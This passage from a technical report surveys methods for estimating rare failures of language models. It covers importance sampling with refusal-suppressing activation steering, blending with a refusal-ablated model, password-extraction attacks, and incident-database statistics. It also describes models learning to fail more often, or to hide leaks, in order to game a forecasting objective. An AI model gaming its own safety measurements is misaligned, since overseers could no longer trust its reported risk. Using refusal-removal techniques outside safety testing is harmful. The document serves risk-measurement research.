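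*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the same work, calls this bias favourable to safety. The newer version is right to be more cautious, because the size of the overestimate depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer therefore can't rely on it as a safety margin. Other ways of assigning rarities in step 3 would remove the average bias, and a developer could then add a margin deliberately.

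A second source of error is that the highest scores may not rise in a straight line. The forecast is too high if they rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster.

The danger is that the test misses a rare type of query that often causes failures. If 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten. In most tests, the line then describes only queries without the trick, and the forecast can be too low by any amount.

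Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real prompts. They calculated how likely each of a set of WildChat messages marked as toxic was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

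An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the result doesn't show whether missing types of query or curvature caused the error. Still, it is better evidence of how the method would do on real traffic than the earlier tendency to over-predict, because WildChat's queries came from many thousands of people, while Jones and colleagues' all came from similar instructions to one model.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the first to forecast failures in the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Without a safeguard, this procedure can make the model fail more often so that a high forecast becomes accurate. In one run, the squared forecast error fell by almost 90% while the highest chance of a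 failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise a risk score.

They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret. About 1 prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Their training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 (nearly 8 in the error itself), while ordinary training to reduce the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both made leaks far rarer. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the method that changes the model less cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

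Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters and checked new prompts only of the kinds used in training. The procedure also needs a deployment-sized collection that already contains the rare attacks. A developer with such a collection can test on it directly, so the training mainly helps someone who will need many later forecasts from small samples. The model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in the reply. The researchers looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

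### Rare queries and rare answers

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one query in a million fails every time, or that every query fails once in a million answers. The expected number of failures is the same, but a tester has to look for them differently. In the first case, the tester has to try new queries, because repeating one gives the same result. In the second, any query will do, but the tester needs either an enormous number of answers or a way to make failures more common.

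Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per question. They put 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. First they took one answer per request, always choosing the model's most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request, about 3 million per model.

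| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in that column even if the tested model never did anything wrong. The judge can't have made mistakes that often for every model, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which implies at most about 1 false flag in 50,000 answers if errors were spread evenly. But it could have made more mistakes on the way another model refuses, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

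The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also samples repeatedly, and multiplies the measured failure probability by the number of queries to get expected failures. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, while the broadest also includes gibberish and anything else that isn't a refusal.

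### Importance sampling

Sampling millions of answers for every model is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different model that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference. For a fixed query, the estimate is

> failure rate ≈ average over sampled answers of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the modified model)

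The ratio is called the weight. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Anyone with access to both models can therefore calculate an answer's weight without waiting for the original model to produce that answer.

In this invented example, only two harmful answers are possible, and the tester draws 100 answers from the modified model.

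| Answer | Original model | Modified model | Weight | Times drawn | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 20 | 0.008 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.30 | 0.000067 | 30 | 0.002 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.50 | not needed | 50 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.010, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 100 answers from the original model, the tester would have had a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

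The method goes wrong when the modified model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, which the original gives 1 time in 10,000 and the modified model only 1 time in a million. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000, but 100 draws will almost certainly miss the third answer, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the third answer does appear, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 100%. The estimates are right on average over endless repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off.

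Angell and colleagues therefore keep the modified model close to the original. They weaken its tendency to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They also blend its word probabilities with the original's and can hand the answer back to the original model after the first few words. An automatic search picks the combination that should give the steadiest estimates. With these adjustments, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of 10,000 ordinary ones, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, though it was tested on only 20 leading questions for each.

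The check covered only requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained at least one harmful answer, since otherwise there was nothing to compare the estimate with. It therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000. Much smaller estimates rest on the theory, including some of the published ones, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

Small changes of wording had a large effect on estimated failure rates. Another model reworded each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails when users ask the same thing in their own words. Rare queries are also harder to distinguish from rare answers,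 because a request that almost never fails may be very similar to one that often does.

Angell and colleagues combine their method with extreme-value theory. They used the estimated rates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst rate among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This addresses a limitation of Jones and colleagues' method, which mostly relied on the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling took too much compute. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups, and predicting the worst case for entirely new requests should be harder.

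### Searching for rare inputs

Importance sampling can also change the queries instead of the answers. Wu and Hilton studied this earlier in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using very small models with one, two and four layers, whereas a large chatbot has dozens. They fed the models random strings of text and asked how often a particular word fragment would be the most likely continuation. The models always gave the same output for the same input, so an output was rare only because the inputs that produced it were rare.

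The researchers ran about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method used only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the output and reweighted them, did best. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it into the tail did worse, but mostly beat random sampling. The setting is far from real use, since a developer worried about a single word fragment could filter it out.

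Parulekar and Liu (2026), in the later paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report a weakness in importance sampling that matters for safety. For the rarest outputs, it often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. They introduce a new method that uses the model's internal activity and compare it with the best of Wu and Hilton's methods of that type. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. The older method tends to overestimate, and it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the older method, while an insurer would have to correct for its bias before setting a price.

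Outsiders who can only send queries to a commercial model cannot use methods that rely on its internal activity or exact probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and replies. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, create variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst 10%, a severity level reached after four rounds has an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The method works only for failures that vary in severity, such as the excessively long and endlessly repetitive replies they studied.

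As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. However, the probability applies to artificial prompts that the researchers produced with the help of another model, and using a different helper model changed the results substantially. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment. They add that deployment simulation has the opposite problem, with realistic prompts but too few of them to measure how often rare events occur.

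### Extrapolating back from a modified model

Pernice and Aranguri propose a simpler use of a less safe model in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post. They take Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. For each word of a response, they blend the two models' predictions in a chosen proportion. Blends with a large share of the unsafe version comply with harmful requests often enough to measure. They then extend the trend across blends to estimate how often the unmodified model complies.

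The extension works because the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model grows. Suppose a blend that is 40% original complies with a request 10% of the time, and one that is 60% original complies 1% of the time. Each additional 20 percentage points of the original model cuts the rate tenfold, so the forecast is 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% for the original model itself. A few hundred answers are enough to measure the first two rates roughly, but measuring the last one directly would take tens of thousands.

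Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. They tried to predict which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling.

That result is promising but limited. Their measure depends only on whether a method puts requests in the right order, so a method that overestimated every rate a hundredfold would get the same score. Estimating harm requires the rates themselves. Their version of importance sampling also drew answers directly from the unsafe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues found important, so a better-tuned version might have closed some of the gap. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line for only one model and one way of removing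 refusals, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

### Choosing between the methods

The savings below come from different experiments and measure different things, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Needs | Saves | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from a clean test | Independent, representative trials | Nothing | Later uses resemble the trials |
| Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | An elicitation probability for each test query | Forecasts for up to 900 times as many queries as in the test | The tail stays straight, and the test contains every type of query that often fails |
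| Importance sampling of answers (Angell and colleagues) | Both models' word probabilities and a way to modify the model | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | The modified model readily produces the original's failures |
| Blending with an unsafe model (Pernice and Aranguri) | Both models' word probabilities at every step | Up to 30 times fewer answers | The trend continues to the original model |
| Repeated selection of prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts, replies and a graded measure of severity | Estimates from as few as 200 replies | The artificial prompts are a useful standard |

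A developer has the access that all of these methods require, so the choice depends mainly on what makes the failure rare. For a known list of dangerous requests, the developer can use importance sampling or blending to find which ones the model will eventually answer. For a large and varied stream of queries, the line through the highest scores is more relevant, preferably with elicitation probabilities from importance sampling. The clean-test bound is the weakest result, but it is a useful check on the others because it is the only one in the table that needs no assumption about the shape of a tail or the behaviour of a second model.

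Schwarzer and Niekum raise a practical objection to methods that work by producing many failures. A chatbot tested this way produces a file of harmful text that somebody has to store safely, and an agent that can move money or delete data could do damage during the test unless every tool is simulated.

### Situations missing from the inputs

All these methods start from a set of queries, and none can detect a type of situation that the set doesn't contain. Making the model less safe changes its answers to those queries but doesn't add new ones. Extrapolating a trend assumes that the unseen queries are similar to the tested ones.

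The Good–Turing estimate, used in ecology, gives a rough chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. A biologist who has caught 1,000 animals can estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by 1,000. In the same way, if a developer reviews 1,000 sessions of a coding agent and finds five types of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 0.5%.

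*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer who checks an ordinary 95% bound after every session and stops as soon as it looks good enough will stop too early more than 5% of the time. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was even tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound that is valid only if checked once.

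This puts an upper limit on the total probability of new types of failure, which none of the other methods do, but it doesn't measure how much harm they would cause. The limit holds only if the sessions are independent draws from the same mix of tasks as later use, or from one that differs in a known way, so coding sessions recorded this year can't be used to estimate how often an agent will fail at payroll next year.

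Suppose customers of the invented pharmacy app start asking about medicines for their pets, and the test has no questions about animals. The highest scores for human medicines would not reveal errors about pets, and neither would a less safe version of the model, which would only answer the questions about humans worse. Testers who think of pets in advance can write a thousand such questions and use any of the methods to help estimate how often the app gets them wrong.

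## Reading incident reports: counts, under-reporting and growth in use

News reports of harm may be the first evidence of a type of failure that no tester thought of. Several organisations collect these reports, and their totals have risen steeply. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen outside the laboratory. A rising total is much weaker evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because it can rise for other reasons.

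### Three factors behind a count

> recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the records

In the invented example, the general chatbot injures 48 people a year. Suppose that one injury in 12 makes the news. The next year, traffic triples, an update halves the risk per question, and a lawsuit alerts journalists, who now report one injury in six.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
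|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about combining medicines | 60,000 | 180,000 | × 3 |
| Injuries per 1,000 questions | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 0.5 |
| Injuries | 48 | 72 | × 1.5 |
| Share of injuries that reach the records | 1 in 12 | 1 in 6 | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 4 | 12 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents triple, although injuries rise by only 50% and the risk per question halves. Someone who sees only the last row can't tell this from a year in which the chatbot became three times as dangerous.

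The share of incidents that people report can be very small. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the US complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and about 73,000 in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. If 4.8% of victims complained in both years, the number of victims rose from about 1 million to 1.5 million. But if the share who complained rose to 7.3% in 2025, the number of victims didn't change. The surveys behind the 4.8% figure date from 2005 to 2017, so they can't show which happened.

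### How the databases collect cases

The two best-known public collections depend mainly on news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and human editors decide which ones describe an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, mostly after coming across a story in their own reading. The total could therefore change if a few dozen people changed their habits.

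The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which has no such bottleneck. Its software groups news articles in many languages, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated stories. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. But it groups articles over only four days, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death can appear as a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular cases.

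A harm has to pass six steps to enter either collection. Someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and give the record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If 70% of the remaining cases passed each step, only 12% would pass all six. If a patient bleeds after following the hypothetical chatbot's advice, the case may be lost at the second step because the emergency doctor never asks where the advice came from.

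Sudden, dramatic harms get through these filters when the people harmed speak English and can make themselves heard, as in a robotaxi crash in the US. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such a crash with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem.

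Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The annual total stayed below 100 until 2022. In the OECD monitor, the monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. The AI Incident Database keeps adding cases to past years, so its current totals may differ from those in the report.

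The same report includes a survey of businesses, which does not depend on press coverage. In both years, 8% of respondents had experienced an AI incident. Among those businesses, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This could mean that the same companies were using more AI, that their systems were failing more often, or that their staff were getting better at noticing incidents.

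The databases can also increase the attention that leads to more reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### A test against mandatory reports

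For most harms, nobody can check a count based on news reports against the true number. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and report their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the driverless-car cases in the AI Incident Database. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions.

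The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. They applied the same rules to both sources, which gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur even if the database contained no information, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

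Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, the agreement expected by chance was 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. For comparison, when Mengesha and colleagues had people judge whether entries in the same database described an injury involving a driverless car, pairs of judges reached an average kappa of 0.56.

Other comparisons were almost as poor. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could be chance. A statistical method for finding lasting shifts detected five in the state's reports but only two of those in the database. The three missing from the database probably include the changes in testing early in the pandemic.

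The kappa somewhat understates how well the database matches the state's reports. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rules assign such months to a separate phase. The state's reports contained at least one collision every month, so these 46 months could never match. In the other 39, the two sources agreed about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. The paper's stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so its count of months may be wrong. Because the database has so few incidents, its annual totals might follow the state's reports better than its monthly phases do, but the study didn't test this.

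Even so, the result is a serious warning, because news-based databases record events like driverless car crashes best, and the agreement is probably worse for harms that get less news coverage. The finding is more credible because Sean McGregor, a co-author, works for the organisation behind the database.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same records. By reading the cases, they identified three turning points: the first incident involving a Waymo car in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the history of the industry. A fair test would require experts to identify the turning points without knowing when they happened.

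### From 0.15% of users to a trend in self-harm conversations

Mengesha and colleagues attempted a fuller estimate for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated how many conversations there were in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

The databases were little help. A language model found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, but nearly all of these came from two entries that described no particular incident. One of the two was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained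 for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore built the estimate from usage data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

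The calculation has three steps.

1. Estimate the weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of them in the US (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gives about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. Count 0.15% of these users each week as one relevant conversation each, and add up the weeks.
3. Multiply by the share of undesired responses, which the researchers put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

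| Estimates for the US | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last ratio as 3/1.7, but it should be 1.7/3.)

The number of undesired responses rose because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per unit of exposure is falling. The rise in the annual total from 2.4 to 4 million obscures a decline in late 2025. Under the same assumptions, monthly undesired responses rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to roughly 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 by December.

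The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% holds for every week of both years and for every chatbot.
- Each user counted has one relevant conversation a week.
- Other companies' chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT's default model did at the time.
- Results from OpenAI's tests apply to ordinary conversations.

An error in either of the first two would change the number of conversations and the number of undesired responses by the same proportion, so it would have little effect on the rate. The third is doubtful for AI companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

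The fourth assumption contradicts the source. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning and shows how much the failure rate depends on the test. The October update cut it from 12.6% to 6.7% on one set of self-harm cases and from 19.5% to 11.0% on another. The rates in ordinary conversations could be far below 60% and 33%.

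An error in the level of these rates would matter less if the relative improvement were right, but that is uncertain too. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, the main default model before August 2025. If the October rate was 8%, GPT-4o's was about 17%. The annual rate would then have fallen only from about 17% to 14%, and the number of undesired responses would have grown by a factor of about two and a half. The clinicians and OpenAI's automatic grader used different tests, so this alternative isn't clearly better, but it shows how much of the apparent improvement depends on the assumed reduction.

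Mengesha and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the uncertainty in their result, assuming that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Their formulas put the probability that the rate fell by more than 5% at about 82%, then deliberately reduce the weight because the direction is uncertain, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. The simulation also treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the researchers calculated the number of undesired responses from the number of conversations. The share of undesired responses matters most, and the factors of 2 and 1.5 are only rough guesses.

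Most importantly, the calculation doesn't estimate how often an undesired response leads to an injury. In some of the 4 million conversations, the user may have called a friend after a poor answer, while in others the user may have been in danger whatever the chatbot wrote. Dividing the few recorded cases by 4 million wouldn't give the chance of harm either, because the databases miss most cases and reports rarely establish what the chatbot contributed.

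Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. To estimate AI-assisted data breaches at large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues used the annual reports of Verizon, a telecoms company that collects breach data from many organisations. Recorded breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall is probably due to a change in the mix of organisations contributing data. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trend, which is more useful than a rate calculated from those numbers.

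### Dividing all incidents by all use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure incidents relative to use for AI in general, much as deaths per mile does for cars. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, set both to 1 in 2023, and divided the incident index by the usage index.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
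| Cases in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation, complaints from EU users and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI | Tokens (pieces of text) that models process |
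| | Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. Incidents per unit of usage were therefore 19.6% of their 2023 level, a fall of about 80%. Leaving out any one series put this percentage between 11.2% and 30.9%. When two series were left out, incidents per unit of usage still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left only the two companies' disclosures in the incident index, and these have little or no data for 2023.

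These checks show that the direction doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't correct a bias that affects several at once. If the chance that an incident reached the records had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have dropped by about as much with no improvement in safety. A fall that steep seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs growing media attention in the AI Incident Database, as people get used to AI failures and stop reporting them.

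The incident index also combines very different events, such as lawsuits, which allege harm, and account bans, which may have prevented it. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, which makes their products look worse. A single policy change can dominate a year's figures. When OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared conversations, it removed the links in bulk, and those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals.

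Measures of usage have similar problems. Models that reason at length process far more tokens to answer the same question, which raises the usage index without creating any new opportunity for harm. The results also depend heavily on which series are used. Cases in the AI Incident Database per dollar of company spending on models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years. OpenAI's moderation figures per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, fell to 87.5% of their 2024 level in one year.

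Three annual points are too few to establish a statistical trend. Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is growing faster than incidents, which is probably right. The 80% fall should not be used to predict next year's rate or to set a price, and it does not show whether incidents are becoming more severe. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did the analysis and has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

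### What reporting duties would add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on news. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed such laws specifically for AI.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | August 2026 in the original Act |
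| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | January 2027 |

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, wrote in April that the EU's reporting rules would take effect in August. Companies may have to comply later, because EU lawmakers were then considering a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

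These duties should uncover some serious cases that never reach a newspaper, but they won't produce a public count of AI harms. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and those about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The California and New York laws don't require publication either. The invented chatbot's four injuries a month would also fall far below their thresholds.

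The reporting duties also don't establish a rate of harm, because an incident report adds to the number of harms without showing how many uses produced them. The EU separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release and collect relevant data, but it doesn't specify how they should analyse it. California's rules for driverless cars are more useful for estimating rates because companies must report their mileage as well as their collisions.

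Regulators who asked for a denominator would have to specify which one. Santoro describes three candidates for hospitals: AI outputs, clinical decisions informed by AI, and patient encounters in which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital has 3 injuries in 1,000 such encounters, which involved 3,000 AI-informed decisions and 300,000 outputs. The rate is 3 per 1,000 encounters, 1 per 1,000 decisions or 1 per 100,000 outputs. Santoro sees the decision as the point where AI affects care, but most hospital records don't show which decisions involved it. Better logging could fix that, but determining whether AI caused the injuries would still require a comparison with care that didn't use it.

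Reports from users can fill some of the gap that company reports leave. Dai and colleagues describe how complaints on social media exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy. They propose a permanent channel for reporting problems with a particular system, so that an evaluator can look for patterns across the reports. Similar schemes have long collected reports of suspected side effects of medicines. Such schemes have the same under-reporting as the news databases, but they can still reveal a sudden change. If complaints about the pharmacy app's advice tripled in the week after an update while its traffic stayed the same, growth in use could not explain the increase, and the developer would have good reason to investigate before anyone knew the true rate.

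## Base rates for a technology with little history

When there have been few incidents, an insurer will struggle to estimate their rate even if every one is reported. Suppose it covers firms against losses caused by their AI agents and has received no claims so far. Dividing zero claims by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which would make the cover almost free, and the 3/n bound gives only an upper limit. To get a usable figure, the insurer needs a base rate from outside its own records and a rule for how far those records should change it.

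### Adding a short record to a prior

The usual rule is the gamma-Poisson update. The insurer writes down its prior view as if it were a record it had already collected, with a claims in b firm-years (a firm-year is one firm insured for one year). It then adds the k claims it has actually seen in n firm-years:

> estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose the prior counts as much as observing 2 claims in 1,000 firm-years. After 500 more firm-years with no claims, the estimate is 2/1,500, or 1.3 per 1,000. With 3 claims in those 500 firm-years, it would be 5/1,500, or 3.3 per 1,000.

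The rule takes its name from two probability distributions. If claims arise independently at a constant rate λ, the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing k of them in n firm-years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). A gamma distribution, proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), describes the insurer's uncertainty about λ. Multiplying the two gives

> λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ)

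which is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. Its mean is the estimate above. It also gives a range. After 500 firm-years with no claim, the rate lies between 0.16 and 3.7 per 1,000 with 95% probability, and after three claims it lies between 1.1 and 6.8.

Actuaries know the same result as credibility weighting. The credibility weight, Z = n/(n + b), is the share of the combined exposure that comes from the insurer's own records:

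> estimated rate = Z × (k/n) + (1 − Z) × (a/b)

The first term simplifies to k/(n + b) and the second to a/(n + b), so their sum is the original formula. In the example, Z is 500/1,500, or one-third. With three claims, the insurer's own rate is 6 per 1,000 and the prior rate is 2 per 1,000. The combined estimate is one-third of 6 plus two-thirds of 2, or 3.3 per 1,000.

The table applies other priors to the same 500 firm-years. Rates are per 1,000 firm-years.

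| Prior | Prior rate | Credibility weight | Estimate after no claims | Estimate after three claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 claims in 100 | 2 | 83% | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 claims in 1,000 | 2 | 33% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 claims in 10,000 | 2 | 5% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 claims in 1,000 | 10 | 33% | 6.7 | 8.7 |

The first three priors have the same rate and differ only in how confident the insurer is in it. After a record with no claims, the highest estimate in the table is 20 times the lowest, so the choice of prior matters far more here than the data.

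The insurer can also check the prior by comparing its predictions with the record. The prior of 2 in 1,000 implies a 44% chance of no claims in 500 firm-years, an 11% chance of three or more, and about a 1 in 7,700 chance of ten or more. If ten claims arrived, the formula would give 8 per 1,000, well below the 20 per 1,000 in the record. The insurer should then drop the prior instead of averaging it with the record, unless the ten claims had a single cause and so were not independent.

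### Choosing the comparison class

Most priors come from a comparison class, a group of similar cases with a longer history. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) considers cyber insurance the closest mature comparison for AI agents. Cyber insurers also started with few claims and a fast-changing risk. Zhu suggests using loss sizes from several related lines of insurance as well, including media liability, product liability and professional liability for technology firms.

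Suppose a cyber insurer has a record of 200 claims in 100,000 firm-years. If it uses this record unchanged as its prior, the 500 firm-years of agent data will get a weight of 0.5%, and the estimate will stay near 2 claims per 1,000 firm-years for decades. The insurer can keep the rate but shrink the record to 2 claims in 1,000 firm-years, which assumes that 100 firm-years of cyber experience are as informative about agents as one firm-year of experience with agents. The insurer has to choose this ratio by judgement, because more cyber data would not determine it.

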